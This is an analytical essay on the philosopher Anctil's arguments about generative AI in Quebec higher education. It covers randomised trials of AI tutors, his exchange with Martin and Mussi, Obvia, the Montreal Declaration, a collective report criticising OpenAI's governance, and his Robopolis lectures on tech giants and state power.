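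This casts doubt on the idea that students will ask for help once nobody can judge them. Khanmigo was free, private and one click away, yet the Tennessee students mostly did not ask it for help. Anctil's exercise partly avoids this problem because asking for criticism is part of the assignment. The Tennessee students were also younger and were working on mathematics problems that had right answers. But a college student who pastes in a paragraph because the teacher requires it may pay no more attention to the reply than those students did.

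A third trial found harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, and reported the results in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course's online platform by 0.90. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their families to attend university. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

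These students were closest in age to Anctil's, and the trial covered several disciplines. It tested access to a tutor within a course, whereas Anctil proposed a particular task that began with a draft and ended with an unassisted exam. Liu and colleagues suggest that a tutor may reduce students' engagement with existing learning activities. Anctil's exercise could do the same if students came to rely on the chatbot's criticism and stopped rereading their own work. Final grades may also include credit for participation and homework, so they are less direct evidence of learning than scores on a supervised exam.

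The trial by Li and colleagues is closer to his plan. It covered 55 classes and 7,200 students over three terms, and instructors designed their own uses of AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using AI at once or a term later. In supervised exams, the classes that started at once scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Nineteen classes had coaching programs that questioned students individually, and most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer.

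The trial is good evidence for combining teacher-led integration with supervised assessment, as Anctil had proposed, but weaker evidence for any single exercise. The instructors typically combined several uses of AI, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked. The courses were also mostly in applied science and mathematics, which rarely involve feedback on arguments in political philosophy.

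Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some of their 334 university students an AI tutor only after a period of independent reading, while others could use it throughout. Those with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the exam, which suggests that making students work alone first is not useful in itself. In Anctil's exercise, however, students write first so that the chatbot has their own reasoning to criticise.

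### The third way and its critics

Anctil places his proposals between two views that he considers dominant in the debate. One, which he calls neoliberal, is that colleges should treat students as customers and adapt to employers' short-term needs. He objects that this betrays higher education as a public good and fails even at preparing students for work. He argues that AI is changing work faster and faster, so training for today's jobs soon goes out of date, and a broad intellectual education prepares students better.

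The other view, which he calls romantic, treats technology as a dehumanising force that education exists to resist. Anctil shares the aim of educating autonomous citizens who can think and speak freely, but he compares AI to writing, printing, the steam engine and electricity, which also changed what it is to be human. He argues that defending traditional education as the only human kind imposes one doctrine on students in the name of protecting them, when colleges should be pursuing truth freely. He thinks this serves activist politics more than education. Under his own "pragmatist and democratic" view, teachers would judge each tool using their expertise, experience and reliable studies.

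He names no defender of the neoliberal view. For the romantic view, he quotes *Bienvenue dans la machine* (welcome to the machine, 2023), a book by Eric Martin and Sébastien Mussi, who also teach philosophy in Quebec colleges. According to Lanoix's (2023) review, the book came out less than three months after ChatGPT, and its first target was online teaching.

A year later, the two philosophers applied their case to ChatGPT in the first of two critiques of generative AI in the Quebec magazine *Relations* (Martin, Mussi and colleagues, 2024, *ChatGPT*). Martin and Mussi accept that plagiarism, bias and unequal access are real problems, but think the threat to how people become fully human is more serious. They argue that people are not born fully human but become so by entering a language, a culture and a society through education. This process breaks down when machines organise a child's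 relation to other people and to the world, and people ask machines to think and judge for them. Martin and Mussi call this the "colonisation" of the lived world by the system, a phrase they borrow from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Martin and Mussi connect this loss to economic power. They argue that companies collect data on students' behaviour, profit from it and use it to control students more easily. Large technology firms thus gain control of education without any democratic decision, and neither students nor teachers benefit. Martin and Mussi want to halt the computerisation of schools until someone proves, beyond all doubt, that it has major educational benefits. They then want to replace the present system with a democratic technology and economy, so they do not reject machines as such. The CSN, a Quebec union confederation, quotes them as saying that rules for using AI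 would not be enough and that colleges should block it.

Anctil's reply is weakest where it turns to his opponents' motives, because an argument may serve a political movement and still be right. Martin and Mussi do much the same when they attribute enthusiasm for AI to a lobby that includes "ethicists craving recognition". The two sides are closer on corporate power than either suggests. Anctil also warns that technology companies create captive customers and push them into adopting their products, and he does not want colleges to become a testing ground for them.

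Anctil has a better answer on what it means to become human. Students have always entered their culture through techniques such as writing and print, so the use of a new one cannot by itself show that education has failed. Lanoix adds that critics such as Paulo Freire and Pierre Bourdieu showed that schools reproduced inequality long before computers, and that it is unclear which Arendt-inspired humanist school Martin and Mussi want to restore. But a printed book does not write the student's essay. If students hand over the work of forming a judgement, the comparison with print offers little reassurance, and Anctil's writing exercise is a better response than his history of inventions.

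The practical dispute is about who has to prove what. Most teaching methods, including lectures and essays, could not meet a standard of proof beyond all doubt. A ban on that basis would last indefinitely, and students would still use chatbots at home. But Anctil recommended his exercise before anyone had tested it. The gains Li and colleagues found now support him, but they would not settle the matter for Martin and Mussi, because exam scores don't show who controls the software or what students lose outside the exam.

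### Training, certified assistants and collaboration

Anctil ends with three proposals. First, Quebec's ministry of higher education should pay for continuing training in digital technology and AI, and for reduced teaching loads so that staff have time to take it. He says, without citing a survey, that the great majority of college teachers lack the basic knowledge they need. The trial across 19 universities gives some support to his point about time. Its instructors had regular video meetings, workshops and technical help, but one still could not get an AI program accurate enough for students in the time available.

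The second proposal is for specialised AI assistants to help teachers with marking, supervision, feedback and tutoring. Anctil considered general chatbots poorly suited to this work and sometimes unsafe. The state or regulated companies would develop the assistants, and an approval process would check that they were effective, safe and of proven educational benefit. Teachers could then spend more time on individual students and on their own research.

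This requirement brings him closer to Martin and Mussi than his criticism of them implies, since he too wants proof of benefit before colleges adopt such a tool. It would also be hard to apply, because developers change their models often and an assistant that passed its tests in September might behave differently by January. An approval process would have to test each major update or require developers to keep the approved version unchanged.

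Quebec has since moved towards common guidance. According to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, the minister announced in August 2024 a national consultative body on AI in higher education, after a report by the province's education council and its commission on ethics in science and technology. The body's members worked on a shared vision and principles, which are looser than the certification Anctil wanted.

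His third proposal is that people and AI systems should learn to work together. He expected many teachers to see AI programs as a threat to their autonomy, dignity and sense of competence. Drawing on research into human-machine interaction, he argues that people are much less afraid of being replaced or supervised once they learn to work with humble, helpful assistants. This doesn't show that teachers' jobs are safe, since a teacher may feel at ease with an assistant that later becomes a reason to hire fewer teachers.

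Citing the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, Anctil therefore also says that teachers, their unions and college managers must claim the right to make real choices about the technology. The college teachers' federation within the CSN has adopted a similar bargaining position. It wants no AI technology introduced without the unions' agreement, and it wants a joint committee that includes teachers to supervise the technology's use.

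## Obvia, the Montreal Declaration and lectures on the politics of AI

In his 2023 article, Anctil asked what colleges should do about generative AI. His few later statements are mostly about the companies that build it and the governments that are supposed to regulate them. These statements consist of an interview, a contribution to a collective report, and lectures whose abstracts are public.

### Obvia

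The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, set up Obvia to study how AI and digital technology affect society. Université Laval leads it, and 23 universities and colleges belong to it. Obvia's *Our mission* dates the founding to 2019, though its 2026 report gives 2018. In 2023 the agency renewed Obvia's mandate for five years. The mandate is to support the development of AI in Quebec as well as study its effects.

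More than 240 researchers belong to the network, according to Obvia's home page. One is Simon Dubé, Anctil's co-author on erobotics, who is now at UQAM. Obvia funds research teams through competitions and reports that it divided $837,000 among seven projects in one round. Its research themes are ethics, governance and democracy; health; work and employment; arts, media and cultural diversity; education; the environmental effects of digital technology; and law and cybersecurity.

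Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), the third edition of its research review, focuses in particular on agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. A generative system drafts an email when someone asks for one, while an agentic system might also send it and book the meeting, so a mistake may take effect before anyone can catch it.

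The researchers responsible for the ethics theme ask whether developers should stop at some level of capability, and what say citizens should have in that decision. They discuss a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. They overstate the autonomy of present systems when they write that agentic AI defines its own objectives, because most agents choose their own steps towards a goal a person has given them.

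Anctil calls himself an affiliated researcher of Obvia in his profile on The Conversation. The profile is undated but gives his post at Brébeuf as "2010–2020", so he probably wrote it around 2020 and joined Obvia in its first years. Obvia's members work within its themes, run projects, speak at its events and write for its publications. Anctil gave at least one lecture and helped write a January 2024 report that describes all its authors as members.

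No dated source shows whether he is still a member in 2026. He is not named in the credits of that year's review, but these list only a few dozen people who led or helped with the themes, so his absence is weak evidence that he has left.

### The Montreal Declaration

The Montreal Declaration is older than Obvia's first projects, and some of the same people worked on both. It began in November 2017 at a Montreal forum on the socially responsible development of AI, where the organisers presented a preliminary version. They then asked the public to help improve it, a method they called co-construction, and held workshops in the winter of 2018. Their interim report that June (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018) included the solutions citizens had proposed.

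People could also answer an online questionnaire or send written submissions. The organisers held further events in the autumn and published the final text that December. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018) describes the autumn events. Christophe Abrassart, a design professor, co-directed the consultations and worked on *Démarche et méthodologie*, the account of their method. He now shares responsibility for Obvia's environmental theme.

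The questionnaire covered seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. In Gibert's *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, equity, solidarity and diversity all come under justice, and prudence comes under several headings. The final Declaration has ten principles:

- well-being
- respect for autonomy
- protection of privacy and intimacy
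- solidarity
- democratic participation
- equity
- diversity and inclusion
- prudence
- responsibility
- sustainable development

*La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* aims to provide an ethical framework for developing and using AI, guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and open a national and international discussion. The Declaration is voluntary, and its principles can conflict. If a hospital wants to train a diagnostic system on its patients' records, the principle of well-being may favour the project while the principle of privacy counts against it. The people in charge have to decide how much weight to give each principle.

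Anctil's known connection with the Declaration is that he refers others to it. In a March 2019 interview, Otis asked him about the main ethical factors in AI. Anctil said they were well known and mentioned building beneficial and unbiased systems with democratic goals, protecting workers and limiting the use of AI in war. He then told students to read the Declaration, saying, "It's all there." When he listed his qualifications earlier in the interview, he didn't mention any part in drafting the Declaration.

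His remark is only partly right about war, the subject he had studied longest. The Declaration requires that humans make any decision to kill and remain responsible for it. This rules out a weapon that selects and kills people by itself, but it doesn't limit other military uses of AI, such as surveillance or planning. Anctil then gave what he called a "different take", his hope that AI might help protect humanity from itself.

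In 2023, Anctil argued that teachers and their unions should have a real choice about the technology, citing four of the Declaration's principles: autonomy, responsibility, well-being and inclusion. In a January 2024 report, Obvia used the Declaration to criticize a particular company.

### Whose interests and whose values

Eleven Obvia members, including Anctil, wrote *Un an après l’arrivée de ChatGPT* (Marchildon, Boine and colleagues, 2024). Their fields included ethics, law, philosophy, management and neuropsychology. They do not say who wrote which part, so its conclusions can only be attributed to the group.

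The group doubts that AI companies will put the public interest ahead of their own, and OpenAI is its main example. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised AI for the benefit of all humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could make limited profits, and it later received about 13 billion US dollars from Microsoft. Microsoft wanted to bring products to market before its competitors and had disbanded a team that studied the possible effects of its technology.

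In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been open with it. He soon returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat on the board. The group sees this as one of many signs of Microsoft's growing power over OpenAI. But most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave, so Microsoft's influence doesn't fully explain his return. The episode is better evidence that a non-profit board could not hold the company to its mission once investors and staff opposed it.

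The group calls a related danger the "illusion of virtue". A company that talks about ethics gains public trust, so people watch it less closely and regulators may give it more freedom. The group contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which it says had chosen to avoid speeding up the AI race. Anthropic has since become one of the leading companies in that race, which supports the group's broader point that good intentions are not a sufficient safeguard.

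The group then asks whose values AI systems should follow. Developers use "alignment" to mean making a system act according to human goals and values. OpenAI trained its models partly on people's ratings of their answers, but the company decided what counted as an acceptable answer. The group argues that everyone affected by the systems should have a say in that decision. It also extends alignment to how companies sell their products, since a well-behaved chatbot can still do harm if a company releases it carelessly.

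Here the group tests OpenAI against the Montreal Declaration. It finds that OpenAI neglected democratic participation, because outsiders could not examine or debate how the company chose its values. It also doubts that OpenAI respected well-being, because the Kenyan workers who labelled data for its systems earned low wages and faced disturbing material. On transparency, it cites an index in which OpenAI scored 47 per cent, though this was above the index's average for developers.

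The dispute over prudence is harder to settle. Under the Declaration, developers should anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible. Altman had argued that a laboratory cannot reveal every problem, so companies should release their products and make their mistakes while the stakes are low. The group accepts that nobody can foresee everything, but says that OpenAI anticipated too little and that some effects on work and learning may be irreversible. Altman's argument works for faults that a company can correct quickly, but it is much weaker if a generation of students learns to write less well, because those students will have left school by the time anyone measures the loss.

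The group's alternative also has problems. A company that adopted the Declaration would still have to decide how a chatbot should answer a user who asks about the risks of a dangerous drug. The principle of autonomy supports a frank answer, but the principle of prudence may support a guarded one. A public debate can settle the general policy, but somebody has to apply it to millions of conversations. People who attend workshops in Quebec also cannot speak for ChatGPT's users in other countries. These difficulties don't justify leaving the choice to the company, but they make democratic alignment much harder than consulting an existing charter.

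### The "copilot" argument

Marchildon and colleagues cite two texts by Anctil from 2023. They use his article on higher education to show that students were already using AI in their assignments before ChatGPT. The other is an interview he gave to Annie Labrecque of *Québec Science*, dated 27 October, about Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software. Microsoft launched it on 1 November for large businesses that bought at least 300 licences.

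The group credits Anctil with the argument that the product's name, "Copilot", suggests a passive tool supervised by an active professional who stays in command and takes responsibility for the result. On his account, the name reassures people about a profound change in their work and hides the fact that the software will replace part of their thinking.

Elsewhere in the report, the group describes how this could happen. Software such as a spreadsheet is designed for users who know their job and control each step. Someone who gives a task to generative AI has to trust its abilities instead. Professionals save time by delegating more, and have less and less reason to check the results.

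Suppose an accountant uses the assistant to draft tax advice. She checks every line of the first 50 drafts and finds two mistakes. Careful checking takes almost as long as writing, so she begins to skim and uses the time she saves to take on more clients. When a mistake gets through, she is still responsible for it. After a few years she may find it harder to write such advice herself, and employers may pay less for the skill.

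The group admits that such effects are still poorly understood. It also cites an estimate that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work tasks, equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. This does not necessarily mean that those jobs would disappear. If software takes over a quarter of the accountant's tasks, her firm might dismiss a quarter of its accountants, or keep them all and give them more work. The group therefore wants professional bodies and unions to examine the risks before they allow AI to take over their members' tasks.

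The argument about the name is less convincing than the one about incentives. An aircraft's copilot is a trained pilot who can land the plane, so the word implies more ability than "tool" does. But the incentive to stop checking would exist whatever Microsoft called its product. It has probably become stronger with the agentic systems in Obvia's 2026 review, which can complete a series of steps before anyone looks at the result.

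The interview also seems to conflict with what Anctil had written about teachers a few months earlier. He had hoped that humble, helpful assistants would make people less afraid of being replaced, but now he criticised Microsoft for offering much the same comfort. The two positions are compatible if the difference is who controls the assistant. He had asked for public approval of educational assistants and a real choice for teachers. Office workers had no such protection when their employers bought Copilot, so their fear of replacement might be justified.

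### Seven courses of action

The group ends with seven courses of action:

1. Adopt binding legal rules at national and international level.
2. Create forms of governance that can adapt as AI changes.
3. Require AI companies to undergo audits and account for their practices.
4. Base the alignment of AI systems on recognised ethical principles and tools.
5. Treat ethics as a continuing process rather than a list of principles.
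6. Help more people gain the skills to take part in decisions about AI.
7. Involve citizens in judging which AI systems are acceptable and in guiding their development.

The legal proposals are the most specific. The group wants separate rules for general-purpose AI, because laws that classify a system by its intended use work badly for a model that can both draft poems and screen job applicants. It also wants independent auditors to check foundation models, at the companies' expense, and officials who can impose penalties without going to court. It criticised Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act for creating a commissioner who lacked this power and depended too much on the industry ministry. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

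The fourth and fifth proposals are in tension. Outsiders can hold a company to a fixed set of principles, but a continuing process can deal with problems that the drafters did not foresee. The group wants both, and says that ethical reflection should start when developers first conceive a system and continue after they release it. Continuing reflection could become a way to delay hard decisions, so the group is right to add sanctions and audits.

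Public participation also takes time and knowledge, and company lobbyists have more of both than most citizens. The group therefore proposes training the public, regulators and developers in AI and ethics. It also calls for continued investment in publicly funded AI, which would give governments an alternative to commercial systems. It does not say how much this would cost or what public AI should do first.

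### The Robopolis lectures

Anctil has given a series of lectures titled "Robopolis", which joins "robot" to the Greek word for a city or political community. Two of the lectures have public abstracts, which outline what he planned to argue but give little of his reasoning. Neither lecture appears to have a published text or recording.

He gave one of these lectures for Obvia and the Centre de recherche en éthique, the Université de Montréal's ethics research centre. Its subtitle, "Prolégomènes à toute philosophie politique de l'IA" (prolegomena to any political philosophy of AI), echoes a title by Kant and suggests groundwork rather than a finished theory. Obvia lists the lecture without a date, next to an event from 2023. The abstract begins with the claim that understanding AI's ethical and political issues requires assessing foundation models' growing capacity to act.

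Anctil and Dubé had already graded erotic machines by their agency in 2020. Agency matters politically because, while a model that only answers questions affects public life through what people do with its answers, one that can send messages or make purchases can do things nobody specifically approved, and it may then be unclear who is responsible for them. The same concern appears in Obvia's 2026 review. The problem also depends on a model's owners, who decide where it may act and for whom.

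The owners are the subject of "Robopolis (4)", which Cégep Garneau's *Penser l’artifice* (2025) announced for 27 October 2025. Its subtitle is "L'artifice du pouvoir, de Hobbes à l'intelligence artificielle" (the artifice of power, from Hobbes to artificial intelligence). In the abstract, Anctil calls the sovereign state the most powerful machine human civilisation has created. Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, which people build by agreeing to obey a common power that can protect them. Anctil sees technology giants and their billionaire leaders as the "première" existential threat to this machine, one he says democratic states do not take seriously.

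"Première" can mean first in time or most important. The historical claim would be hard to defend, since the British East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India. The second meaning is more plausible, but Anctil would need to explain why technology companies threaten states more than war or internal collapse does.

He planned to use modern political philosophy, the economics of new technology and speculative fiction to show that the world is heading towards a "cyberpunk" future. Cyberpunk fiction depicts societies with advanced technology, where most people are powerless and large companies often govern. Anctil called the television series *Alien: Earth*, in which a handful of corporations control the planet, a fairly realistic portrait of that world. The series illustrates his fear but is not evidence of how likely that future is.

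Obvia's 2026 review warns that societies increasingly depend on a few private companies for AI, and that governments and civil society have become less able to steer it. But states still have powers that no technology company has. Marchildon and colleagues noted that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation in 2023 into whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law.

A company that has to answer to a regulator is not sovereign. The more realistic danger is that governments come to rely on a company's systems for so much of their work that they hesitate to use their powers against it, which would weaken the state even if no company replaced it.

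The abstract does not mention republican liberty or non-domination. Hobbes was not a republican, and he wanted a sovereign with indivisible power. Anctil refers to democratic states, but the abstract does not explain how citizens should control a state strong enough to restrain the technology giants. The abstract is also his latest dated public statement on the politics of AI, and there appears to be no record of a 2026 statement by him on AI risk or regulation.
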